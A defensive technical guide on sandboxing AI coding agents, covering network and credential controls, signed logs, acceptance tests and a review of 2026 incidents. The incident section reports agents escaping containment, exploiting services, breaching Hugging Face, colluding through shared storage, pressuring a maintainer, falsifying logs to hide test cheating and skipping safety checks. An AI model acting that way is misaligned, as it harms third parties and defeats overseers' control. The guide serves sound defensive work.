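*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, lists three mandatory controls: restricting network access, blocking file writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files anywhere. The third control covers hooks, start-up commands for local MCP servers, scripts in an agent's "skills", and instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`. Hooks and MCP start-up commands often run outside the sandbox, and a bad settings file in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository.

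The Red Team doesn't want agents to be able to request these changes at all. A person has to edit the files by hand, because someone who is tired of approval requests might approve a harmful one. Its general scheme has four levels:

1. The company blocks access to critical files outside the workspace, and no user can override this.
2. The agent may read and write in its workspace, except for configuration files.
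3. The operator permits specific extra operations that the job needs.
4. The sandbox refuses everything else unless a person approves that one case.

The Red Team wants the operating system to enforce the rules, because an application can inspect a tool call but loses control once the tool starts another program.

Making `.ci`, `.git` and `.cargo` read-only for the coding agent follows this advice. A read-only mount can only cover a path that already exists, so before the agent starts, the operator should also create an empty file or directory for each protected configuration name that is missing.

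No file rule can solve the problem completely, because the agent's job requires it to change source code that developers and build servers run outside its sandbox. The remaining protection is to have someone review the branch before anyone runs it on a machine with valuable credentials.

### Rules that can change during a run

Suppose the coding agent turns out to need a second directory halfway through a repair. Whether the operator can grant this without a restart depends on the mechanism. NVIDIA divides OpenShell's rules this way:

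| OpenShell's rules | When they can change |
|---|---|
| Files | Only with a new sandbox |
| Processes (user account, system calls) | Only with a new sandbox |
| Network destinations | During a run |
| Routes to language models | During a run |

Much of this division comes from how the kernel works. Landlock and seccomp let a process add restrictions but not remove them, so nobody can widen the file rules of a running agent. Network traffic goes through OpenShell's proxy, which can check each new connection against the latest policy. An administrator can also change control group limits during a run by writing a new number to a file.

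Fixed rules are safer in one respect, because an attacker who takes over the policy server can't use it to give a running agent access to more files. They are less convenient when the operator has made a mistake, because the coding agent would have to stop and the operator would have to copy its unfinished work into a new sandbox.

Changeable rules stay current only if updates arrive. According to NVIDIA, an OpenShell supervisor that can't fetch new settings keeps using the last ones that worked. This keeps agents running through an outage, but a withdrawn permission may stay in force. An operator who withdraws a permission should check that the sandbox reports the new policy version, and stop the sandbox if it doesn't.

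### Sandboxes in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox for shell commands. On Linux, the sandbox uses bubblewrap, a tool that builds mount namespaces, and on macOS it uses Apple's Seatbelt. Anthropic says the restrictions also cover any programs a command starts. By default, commands can read and write in the current working directory, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*.

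According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, this sandbox applies to shell commands but not to Claude Code's built-in tools, MCP servers or hooks. To restrict those as well, an operator has to run the whole Claude Code process in Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime or in a container. On Linux, the seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets is optional, and Anthropic's set-up guide has the command to install it. Without the filter, a sandboxed command may be able to reach a supervisor's socket unless file permissions protect it. To check that the sandbox is on, the same guide suggests having a sandboxed command create a file in the home directory. If the file appears and the operator hasn't allowed writes there, the sandbox may be off.

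Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing* repeats the only published figure, Anthropic's finding that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal tests. Fewer prompts may help people read the remaining ones properly, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

A3S keeps its command sandbox in a separate package from AHP. On Linux, the package uses bubblewrap and seccomp to block the network and the host's Unix sockets, and to limit writes to the workspace and a private temporary directory. It protects `.git`, credentials and the agent's own settings, much as NVIDIA recommends. When a command exceeds its deadline, the package kills everything the command started. If the machine can't provide the sandbox, the package returns an error instead of running the command without one. However, its documentation lists no memory or processor limits, so an operator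 who wants to enforce those two fields of AHP's object still needs control groups.

### How much to share with the host

Landlock, seccomp and namespaces all depend on the host's kernel, so a single kernel bug can defeat all three. Stronger isolation puts another layer between the sandboxed program and that kernel. gVisor answers most of the program's system calls itself. A microVM, such as one run by Firecracker, is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few virtual devices.

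| Isolation | Shared with the host | Cost | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and anything the rules don't cover | Almost no delay, but the rules need care | Code the operator mostly trusts, or an extra layer inside the others |
| Container | The kernel | Little delay, and an image to maintain | Untrusted code on a machine that holds nothing else of value |
| gVisor | The kernel, through far fewer calls | Programs that make many system calls slow down, and some don't work | Untrusted code where virtual machines aren't available |
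| MicroVM | The hypervisor and the hardware | Start-up time, and memory for a second kernel | Untrusted code beside other teams' agents or credentials |

The delays vary considerably with the workload. A build that opens thousands of small files would slow down more under gVisor than a long calculation would, so an operator should time the project's own tests before choosing.

None of these levels is perfect. Escapes from containers and virtual machines prompted Airlock's design, and Abdollahi and colleagues also cite research on flaws in gVisor's network code. The NVIDIA Red Team recommends giving the sandbox its own kernel where possible. For the coding agent's tests, that would mean a microVM or an ordinary VM, and the settings in the service file would still be useful inside either.

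*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) provides some evidence on how well containers confine AI models. It introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of test containers with known weaknesses. Each model made five attempts at each task, using up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Large frontier models had high success rates on tasks in the two easiest difficulty levels, which the researchers estimated would take a security professional less than half an hour.

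The easy tasks mostly involved misconfigured containers that had more power over the host than they needed, such as full administrator privileges, write access to the host's files or access to the service that manages containers. A sound configuration grants none of these. The results don't show that typical containers fail often, because the researchers chose containers with weaknesses.

Five attempts per task are also too few to show that a container is safe. If a model fails all five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate, by the study's method, runs from 0 to about 43%. The study is from March 2026, and later models may succeed more often.

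For the coding agent, this makes the configuration the first thing to check, before adopting stronger isolation. A microVM that can write to the host's files would have much the same weakness as a container that can.

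## Limiting network access and protecting credentials

The remaining field in AHP's sandbox object is `allowed_network`. Its example value in the 2.0 document on Docs.rs is `10.0.0.0/8`, which lets programs in the sandbox contact any of the 16,777,216 addresses that begin with 10. These are private addresses, which organisations use for machines on their internal networks. The rule therefore blocks the public internet, so the coding agent could not download libraries from a public registry. But it lets hostile code contact the company's databases, build servers and administration pages, some of which may accept any caller on the internal network.

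### A rule for the coding agent

The coding agent's tests run without a network, so only two of its tools need one: the tool that downloads libraries and the tool that pushes the fix. AHP's field has no place for a host name, a port or a program, but OpenShell's format has all three. A simplified policy might be:

```yaml
version: 1
network_policies:
  registry:
    endpoints:
      - host: packages.example.org
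        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: { method: GET, path: "/crates/**" }
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/cargo
  repository:
    endpoints:
      - host: git.example.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: /team/project.git/info/refs
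              query: { service: git-receive-pack }
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /team/project.git/git-receive-pack
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/git
```

OpenShell refuses any connection that matches no entry. The setting `protocol: rest` makes it check each HTTP request as well as the connection. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, changing `enforce` to `audit` makes OpenShell log a forbidden request and let it through. If an operator tests a policy in `audit` mode and forgets to switch back to `enforce`, OpenShell will keep logging forbidden requests without blocking them.

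The two repository rules match the requests that Git makes during a push, but they can't limit the push to one branch because Git puts the branch name in the request body and the rules check only the method, path and query. The repository server still has to enforce the branch restriction. The defaults in NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* avoid the problem by allowing `git` to clone and fetch from GitHub but not to push.

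In the current schema, the `*` wildcard in a path can match across a slash, whereas an older copy of NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* limits it to one part of the path. A rule written for the older meaning may therefore allow more paths after an upgrade.

### One request through the proxy

An egress proxy is an intermediary that all outgoing traffic has to pass through. In OpenShell, the supervisor does this job. Suppose the download tool runs `cargo` to fetch a library:

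1. `cargo` tries to connect to `packages.example.org`. The sandbox has no other route out, so the request goes to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor finds the host name in the policy, looks up its address and checks that the address is acceptable.
3. It checks that the port and the calling program match the same entry in the policy.
4. It decrypts the request and compares the method and path, such as `GET /crates/parser/1.4.0`, with the rules.
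5. If everything matches, it opens its own encrypted connection to the registry and passes the request on.

The supervisor checks the address in step 2 because a public host name can resolve to a machine inside the company. NVIDIA allows a host name that a rule lists exactly to resolve to a private address, which suits an internal registry. If the name only matches a wildcard, the operator must also have listed the address. An operator who lists an exact name that belongs to someone else is therefore trusting whoever manages its DNS records not to point it at an internal machine.

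Checking the calling program is useful only if that program has a narrow job. One entry in NVIDIA's default policy lists `/bin/bash`, a shell that can run almost anything. The supervisor also relies on a broker running beside the agent to identify the caller, so an attacker who controls the broker could presumably misreport the caller but not reach a forbidden destination.

A long-lived connection can outlast the rule that permitted it. According to the current version of NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, a policy change closes connections opened under the old rules, including WebSockets. According to the older version, such streams kept running. If the supervisor receives an invalid new policy, OpenShell by default refuses all new outgoing connections until a valid one arrives.

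### Addresses, names and request content

| Filter | What it checks | Main cost | What it can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Address and port | Lists go out of date | Services that share an address |
| Host name | Name and port | Lookups need control as well | A download and an upload at the same host |
| Request content | Method, path and sometimes the body | The proxy has to decrypt the traffic | Ordinary and stolen data in a permitted request |

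Address lists work for a few fixed servers but not for large public services. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* notes that GitHub, PyPI and npm use large address ranges that change often, and that an outdated list stops the agent from working. The agent has settings that let traffic to such services bypass the customer's private network, but Microsoft recommends them only until the customer has a firewall that filters by domain name.

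Filtering by host name is easier to maintain, but once a connection to a permitted host is open, the agent can send any data through it. To check individual requests, the proxy has to pose as the destination, so programs in the sandbox must trust a certificate authority that the proxy controls. The proxy then holds the plain text of every request, including passwords, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

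Inspection also breaks programs that use mutual TLS, because the proxy can't complete the handshake without the program's private key. NVIDIA therefore provides a setting, `tls: skip`, that passes such traffic through unread. For GraphQL and MCP requests, OpenShell by default holds at most 64 KiB of the body for inspection, and it doesn't check the MCP server's replies at all. Inspection is still worthwhile for the coding agent because it distinguishes downloads from uploads and one repository from another.

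### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a host by name, it looks up the address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The query is normally relayed to a server run by the domain's owner, so the name in it can carry data out of the sandbox even if the proxy would refuse the connection. A name can have up to 253 characters, which is enough to hold a password.

NVIDIA's Red Team recommends that sandboxes use only designated, trusted DNS servers. A trusted server may still forward a query for an unknown name, so it also needs a list of names it will answer. In September 2026, an agent in training got past OpenAI's DNS name filter.

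OpenShell controls lookups most closely for programs that open ordinary network connections without using a proxy, such as a database client. For these, NVIDIA describes a method that ties each lookup to the connection that follows:

1. The supervisor answers only if the policy permits the name.
2. It checks the real addresses and records them, but gives the program an artificial one.
3. When the program connects to the artificial address, the supervisor recovers the name and checks the port and the calling program.
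4. It connects only to an address that it recorded earlier, so a later change to the DNS record can't redirect the connection.

A wildcard weakens the first step, because `*.example.com` permits a query for any name under that domain, including names with data encoded in them. OpenShell logs failed lookups of permitted names, so an operator might notice many long, unusual ones, but only after the data has left. Exact names are therefore safer.

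This method currently works only with Docker and Podman. An operator also can't add the first rule of this type to a running sandbox, although most other network rules can change during a run.

### Credential substitution

The push tool needs the repository password, which hostile code could steal from the tool's environment. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 17,022 published agent skills that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of them, about 3%. With credential substitution, the tool gets only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real password in the outgoing request.

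NVIDIA's *Providers* describes this process in OpenShell. Git encodes a user name and a placeholder in the usual way for an HTTP password and includes them in its request. The proxy decodes them, replaces the placeholder with the real password, encodes the result again and forwards the request. OpenShell can also replace placeholders in other headers and in URLs, and in some request bodies if the operator turns that on.

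The request has to pass two separate checks. The network policy must allow the program and the destination, and the credential must be tied to that host, port and path. Suppose the policy also lets the agent upload test reports to `reports.example.org`. If hostile code sends the repository placeholder there, the proxy returns HTTP error 403 with the reason `credential_endpoint_mismatch`. It also logs a security finding that contains neither the secret nor the placeholder. The proxy also refuses requests that contain expired or unknown placeholders.

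The proxy can substitute credentials only in requests it can read, so by default OpenShell rejects uninspected connections to any host with a credential tied to it. An operator can override this with `allow_uninspected_credentials`, which deserves careful review whenever it appears in a policy.

The protection also depends on where the real credentials are kept. If the proxy runs in the agent's sandbox, as in OpenShell's older layout, an attacker who takes over the whole sandbox may reach both the proxy and the real credentials. Airlock keeps the real credentials in the supervisor's VM and gives the agent's machine only fake ones. Abdollahi and colleagues add that even if the agent found another route to the network, it would have no real credentials to use there.

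In both systems, hostile code can use the placeholder in any request that passes the checks, so substitution prevents theft but not misuse.

### Approval for a single use

The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), a research design with a reference implementation, also limits misuse. Yu, Geng and colleagues want an agent to cause an operation that needs a secret without gaining "reusable authority", which they define as the ability to cause more than one such operation. Their protocol has three parties. The requester is usually the agent, the authoriser is usually a person, and the custodian keeps the secret in encrypted form. A push would work like this:

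1. The agent proposes an operation, `o`, such as pushing a named commit to `fix/failing-test`.
2. The custodian creates a random value, `r`, that works only once and expires within minutes. It sends `o` and `r` to the authoriser's device.
3. The device displays the operation. If the person approves, the device signs the value below and sends the signature to the custodian, with a key that helps to unlock the stored secret.
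4. The custodian recomputes the value from the operation it holds and checks the signature. It then unlocks the secret, performs the push and returns only the result to the agent.

```text
β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))
```

Here `H` is a hash function, `‖` joins pieces of data, and `label` is fixed text that prevents the signature from being valid for another purpose. If anyone changes the branch in `o` after the person approves it, the custodian computes a different `β` and the signature check fails. The random value prevents reuse of an old approval.

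The guarantee covers only what `o` contains, so `o` needs the commit's ID and a canonical form, just as a supervisor's signed decision does.

Yu, Geng and colleagues list seven security properties. Four are essential:

- Every use traces back to an authorisation.
- The authorisation covers one specific operation.
- The use stays within the approved limits.
- Taking over the agent doesn't reveal the secret.

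The other three protect the secret if an attacker copies the custodian's storage, reads its memory, or obtains a secret from before or after a scheduled change. The researchers argue from standard cryptographic assumptions that SUDP provides six of the seven. Protecting the secret from an attacker who reads the custodian's memory requires special hardware, such as a confidential VM.

The researchers also compared SUDP with other systems. None of the four secret managers and credential proxies tied a secret to an operation the user had approved, and none of the five delegation protocols kept reusable credentials away from a compromised agent. The researchers wrote the criteria themselves and rated the other systems from public documents, so the comparison is more useful for finding gaps than for ranking the systems.

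The SUDP paper reports that the protocol adds less than a millisecond per call. This can't include the time a person takes to approve, which will usually be far longer. One approval per push is reasonable for the coding agent, but one per library download would soon lead people to approve requests out of habit. SUDP permits standing approvals for low-risk operations, though each one restores some of the reusable authority that the protocol is meant to remove.

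### Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Mehta and Agarwal, two Microsoft engineers, describe what went wrong with its earlier designs. None of the four incidents involved an attacker:

| Incident | Boundary that failed |
|---|---|
| The agent's GitHub token expired, and it obtained and stored a new one with a researcher's help | The agent could read the code that fetched its credentials |
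| The agent sent a test image to a public text-recognition service | Nothing restricted outgoing traffic |
| The agent found a customer's password, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory | Nothing removed secrets before the model read them |
| The agent shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of five safety checks | The action took a path that the approval policy didn't cover |

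Microsoft then moved the agent's tools into a microVM, with the control software outside it and outgoing traffic blocked unless a rule allows it. Tools such as `git` receive a handle instead of a password. Each handle works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one request, and the proxy exchanges it for a short-lived credential. The handle is narrower than OpenShell's placeholder, which works for any request that passes the two checks. It resembles SUDP's single-use idea, but a person doesn't have to sign each operation.

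Microsoft says the new design closes the route the agent used to get its own GitHub token. It gives no figures for blocked requests, mistaken refusals or delays, so the evidence is a year of experience that outsiders cannot check. The engineers also report gaps that they closed only recently. In one, the agent could carry out a blocked action through a different tool. In another, an MCP server could add to what it offered after Microsoft had approved it.

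Microsoft's documentation doesn't entirely match the article. Its network integration page says the agent can reach any internet address by default, and that "connectors" bypass the customer's private network during the preview. Its security overview says a separate service issues a short-lived token to the tool process, while the article says real credentials never enter the microVM. The overview also calls credential theft "structurally impossible", which is hard to accept if a tool process holds a token. The pages may describe different versions. Customers should select a restricted network mode themselves and check which credentials their tools receive.

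### What approved requests can still do

#### Sending stolen data to an approved service

The coding agent has to use the repository server, and other people may be able to read projects on the same server. Microsoft makes this point about GitHub, Azure and the package registries, which the agent needs but a thief could also use to receive stolen data. Rules that check each request's method and path help, because they can limit the agent to one project and block uploads to the registry. But even a download request can carry data in its path, so the safest registry is a mirror that the company runs itself, with a fixed list of libraries.

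The proxy should also reject any credential it didn't insert, or hostile code could upload data to somebody else's account on an approved service. For Amazon's cloud services, OpenShell can remove the authorisation a program sends and sign the request with the operator's credentials. It also has an optional filter that removes one common kind of API key from text requests, but NVIDIA calls it a best-effort example and doesn't guarantee that it catches everything.

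#### Connecting agents through a shared service

The documentation agent and the coding agent have separate sandboxes, but both may use the same repository. If the documentation agent is misled, it could leave instructions in a file that the coding agent later reads, or copy private material there. The policy would allow every request, and neither sandbox's log would show contact between the agents.

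Each agent should therefore have its own account, with write access only to its own branches. The supervisor can also label anything another agent wrote as untrusted. Microsoft found a similar problem when several people share one agent, because one user can store something in the agent's memory that affects a more privileged user's session. Microsoft's remedy is to let each user's role determine which memory, tools and credentials are available. These measures don't stop one agent from misleading another through material they both need to read.

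#### Revealing a secret in a response

The proxy inserts the real password after the request leaves the sandbox. If the server repeats the request's headers in an error message, the password reaches the sandbox, because OpenShell doesn't remove it from responses. Abdollahi and colleagues recommend public-key credentials or tokens bound to a key, such as DPoP tokens. If a service accepts only passwords, the proxy could search each response for the password it inserted, though this would miss an altered copy.

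A response can also contain a different secret, such as a database password in a configuration file. Substitution can't help there, because the secret is part of the data the agent asked for. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognised secrets from tool output before the model reads it. The filter will miss unfamiliar kinds of secret, so the operator should replace any password that appears in the agent's records.

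#### Using a valid credential for the wrong purpose

In the virtual machine incident, the agent was authorised to shut machines down, so the proxy would not have blocked it. Narrow credentials reduce the damage an agent can do. For example, the coding agent's repository credential covers only one branch.

For more serious actions, the decision should also depend on evidence. Microsoft currently requires a person to approve every change and blocks deletions. It is developing a separate check that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and whether the evidence for it is recent and confirmed. Under that rule, the shutdown would have gone to a person because the safety checks were missing. The engineers call this the least settled part of their design, and it may misjudge some actions too.

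## Logs, acceptance tests and the incidents of 2026

Many of the failures described so far leave the agent working normally, and the only sign is a log entry or a missing one. This gives an attacker a reason to alter the log. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI found that its models had also sometimes tried to erase or falsify records of their work to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

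### What a log entry should contain

The AHP 2.0 document on Docs.rs lists seven fields for each logged event: the time, session, agent, event type, payload, decision and signature. For the coding agent, an entry also needs:

- the name from the certificate, as well as the `agent_id`
- a sequence number, so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap
- the policy version and the names of the rules that applied
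- a hash of the full payload, if the supervisor removes secrets from the stored copy

The document doesn't specify which component signs the entries. The supervisor should sign them, because hostile code that can read the agent's key could otherwise sign false entries. Even then, a signed entry could be false, because the signature only proves who wrote it.

### HMAC-SHA256 or Ed25519

The document offers two kinds of signature. HMAC-SHA256 uses the same secret key to create and check a signature, while Ed25519 uses a private key to sign and a public key to check.

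Suppose the auditor finds an entry in which the supervisor allowed `coder-3` to push to the main branch. With HMAC-SHA256, the auditor needs the secret key to check the entry, and anyone with that key could have written it. The entry therefore can't settle a dispute between the auditor and the administrator. Every extra system that checks the log also needs the key, which gives an attacker another place to steal it. With Ed25519, the auditor has only the public key, so a valid entry must have come from someone who holds the supervisor's private key.

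Ed25519 is the better choice for the coding agent's log because that log has an outside reader. HMAC-SHA256 is adequate if only the supervisor checks its own log, for example to find disk damage. HMAC-SHA256 is also faster, but the difference hardly matters for a few hundred events per repair.

Neither method reveals a deletion by itself. If someone removes the entry for a blocked push, the signatures on the other entries remain valid.

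### Hash chains

A hash chain links each entry to the one before it:

```text
hash 1 = SHA-256(entry 1)
hash 2 = SHA-256(hash 1 ‖ entry 2)
hash 3 = SHA-256(hash 2 ‖ entry 3)
hash 4 = SHA-256(hash 3 ‖ entry 4)
```

Suppose entry 2 records that the supervisor blocked a push, and an attacker changes `block` to `allow`. A verifier recomputes hash 2 and gets a different value from the stored one. If the attacker also replaces the stored hash 2, hash 3 no longer matches, and the same applies to each later hash up to the end of the log. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle also breaks the chain.

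An attacker could still recompute every hash from the altered entry onwards. Signing each hash prevents this only while the signing key is safe, and anyone who has taken over the supervisor probably has the key. Deleting the end of the log is easier and doesn't require the key. Entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves, so nothing shows that entries 3 and 4 existed.

The verifier therefore needs to get the log's length and last hash from a place the attacker can't change. This outside record is called an anchor. The coding agent's supervisor could send its latest sequence number and hash once a minute to an append-only server run by another team. An attacker who took over the supervisor 40 seconds after the last anchor could rewrite those 40 seconds, but if they changed any earlier entry, the log would no longer match the anchor. An anchor shows that entries are missing but can't restore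 them, so the other server should also keep copies of the entries.

### Airlock's ledger

Airlock, the research design that puts the supervisor in its own confidential VM, includes a log of this kind. The log records the policies in force, each decision about a file, each connection the sandbox opens, and each connection or DNS query that leaves the supervisor's VM. To save space, it combines all the reads and writes of an open file into one record, but records every creation, renaming and deletion separately.

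Abdollahi and colleagues anchor these records in four steps:

1. The ledger puts each record in a canonical form, numbers it and chains it to the previous one with SHA-256.
2. Every two seconds by default, it closes a group of records, called a window, and computes a Merkle root, a single hash that depends on every record in the group.
3. It sends the root, the latest chain hash and the range of sequence numbers to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. Each entry also holds the records themselves, up to a limit of 8 KiB, and a count of any that don't fit.
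4. The service returns a signed receipt, which the ledger stores beside the window.

While the agent is idle, the ledger adds a heartbeat record every ten seconds. If the heartbeats are missing too, the verifier detects that the ledger itself has stopped.

Airlock opens a new HTTPS connection only after the service has anchored its record, because a connection can't be undone once it has left the device. In the tests, anchoring took 259 milliseconds on average. Tasks opened an average of 14.6 such connections, which added 3.8 seconds per task. File accesses don't wait for anchoring, and recording them took about 0.07 seconds per task.

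An attacker who takes over the supervisor's VM and steals the ledger's key can add false records from then on, but can't change anything already anchored. They can also destroy the last few seconds of records for file accesses, unencrypted web requests and DNS queries, though not for new HTTPS connections. If they delete the local log as well, any records that didn't fit within 8 KiB are lost, leaving only their counts.

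The chain begins with the VM's attestation token, which ties the records to the software the VM started with. A verifier still has to trust Microsoft's service to keep its entries unchanged. The ledger also omits incoming traffic and, for network operations, stores only details such as the destination, so a push containing a stolen password would look like any other connection to the repository server.

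For the coding agent, such a ledger would be most useful when compared with the AHP log. If the ledger shows that a test file disappeared and the AHP log has no matching `pre_action`, something deleted the file without requesting authorisation.

### An acceptance test

Before giving the coding agent real work, its operator can try seven things that the system should refuse or detect:

| Action | Expected result | Evidence |
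|---|---|---|
| Connect with a certificate from the wrong CA, then with none, and try to read a reply | The connection fails, at the latest on the first read | A rejected handshake in the proxy's log, and no event in the supervisor's |
| Connect with the certificate for `writer-1` and send an event with the `agent_id` `coder-3` | The supervisor rejects the event and raises an alarm | A log entry with both names |
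| As `coder-3`, send `memory_recall`, which its permissions don't include | The supervisor returns a JSON-RPC error and no stored facts | A permission error in the log, not a `block` |
| Stop the supervisor and have the agent run a command that creates a marker file; repeat with the supervisor frozen | The agent doesn't run the command | No marker file, and a connection error or timeout in the agent's log |
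| Have a test create a file outside `/workspace` | The write fails | An error in the test output, and no new file on the host |
| Have the download tool look up and contact a server that the operator owns but the policy doesn't list | The DNS server refuses the name and the proxy refuses the connection | Refusals in both logs, and no trace in the records of the outside server or its DNS |
| In one copy of the log, change a `block` to `allow`; in another, delete the last ten entries | The verifier rejects both copies | The number of the altered entry, and a mismatch between the shortened copy and the anchor |

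Before each test, the operator should confirm that the same request succeeds with the right certificate, identifier, event type and destination, because a broken network connection would also produce several of the expected refusals.

AHP's own HTTP server in releases 2.0.2 and 2.3.1 would fail the first, second and last tests because it doesn't check credentials or sign a log. The coding agent's set-up can pass only with the proxies, the identity check and the separate log.

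The test results also go out of date. OpenAI concluded from its July incident that gaps often appear through human error or through several unrelated changes over days or weeks. It recommends that organisations use their own AI agents to attack their controls continuously. A small team could at least repeat the seven tests after every upgrade or policy change, although the tests can't find a flaw that nobody has thought of.

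### What went wrong in 2026

In the 2026 incidents described below, agents running on capable models exploited software flaws, used credentials they had found and tried to deceive people. All the incidents happened during testing or training, often with some of the safeguards in customers' versions switched off. The published accounts don't mention AHP, so they are evidence about these kinds of control rather than about the protocol itself.

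#### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran seven models on two simulated networks in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
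| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These rates don't predict how often other agents would behave this way. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left in public.

AISI relied on virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems, and they did. No technical control kept the agents to their task on the internet. AISI had opened internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outside people and systems alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

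In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but considered that several cases had come close to causing it.

AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding to these tests the detailed network controls its other evaluations already had, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Staff will have to justify internet access each time and check that each task has a permitted solution.

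OpenAI reports that in one of the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions, the agent used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left publicly visible. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, but its plan for that server failed.

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in isolated containers without direct internet access. Agents got software packages from Artifactory, an internal service that kept copies of packages from public registries. Artifactory could make requests to the internet, and many workloads shared one credential for it.

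The package service was the main boundary that failed. The shared credential let agents leave messages there for one another, and previously unknown flaws in the service let them reach the internet. Agents also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

From 11 to 13 July, they ran commands on 41 production workers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four of its private code repositories. They were looking for answers to their evaluation tasks.

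OpenAI's technical report shows several missed chances to stop them:

| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | No general halt |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged network scanning | Staff traced it to the evaluation and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had administrator access to the package service | They took it offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and rebuilt the service |
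| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service, a day after cyber evaluations resumed | None, because OpenAI hadn't noticed |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to evidence of the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face |

OpenAI had evidence of trouble before the break-in, but the managers responsible for incident response didn't grasp its significance. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), monitoring also didn't cover every training and inference workload that used tools.

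Some tasks may have been impossible, as at AISI. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except for a controlled cache that some jobs need. It runs them in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control. New monitoring examines the models' reasoning and actions and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

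OpenAI estimated afterwards that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, its staff had already let a run continue after one alert.

#### Anthropic's third-party evaluations

Anthropic reported that Claude models had reached the internet from evaluations set up by third parties and gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Bhushan's *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (2026). Judging from this brief account, the most likely explanation is that someone left the network open on tests meant to stay on simulated systems, so the models had no boundary to get past.

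#### OpenAI's name filter

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes this to a gap in DNS name filtering. The agent sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France.

The harm seems to have been slight, but a second control, the automatic shutdown, also failed. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A human reviewer had acknowledged the alert within three minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. The reviewer may have assumed that the run would stop by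 itself.

OpenAI paused training with tools for its most capable models and abandoned training this model. On 23 October, it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes offline environments, several layers of isolation and a return to frontier training.

OpenAI also had its strongest models attack its containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings are a reason not to rely on a virtual machine alone.

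### Three kinds of failure

Bhushan distinguishes containment failures, in which an agent defeats a security control, from authority failures, in which it misuses access it already has. Misconfiguration should be a separate category because it needs a different remedy. If somebody leaves network access enabled, for example, a stronger sandbox doesn't help.

| Incident | Failed isolation | Wrong configuration | Authority broader than intended |
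|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | None | Some prompts suggested that no permitted solution existed | Main cause: open internet access for agents that needed it to download tools |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Main cause: flaws in the package service and an escape from the sandbox | Some tasks may have been impossible | One credential shared by many workloads |
| Anthropic | None reported | Probably the main cause: tests could reach the internet | Access to real systems, presumably instead of simulated ones |
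| OpenAI, 20 September | Main cause: a gap in the name filter | Possibly the filter or the automatic shutdown | None reported |

The last two rows are the least certain. Anthropic's case may have involved more than an open network, and a gap in a filter could be a software flaw or a missing rule. The categories also overlap in the July case, where better isolation would have kept the agents off the internet and separate credentials might have slowed them down.

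### Which controls would have mattered

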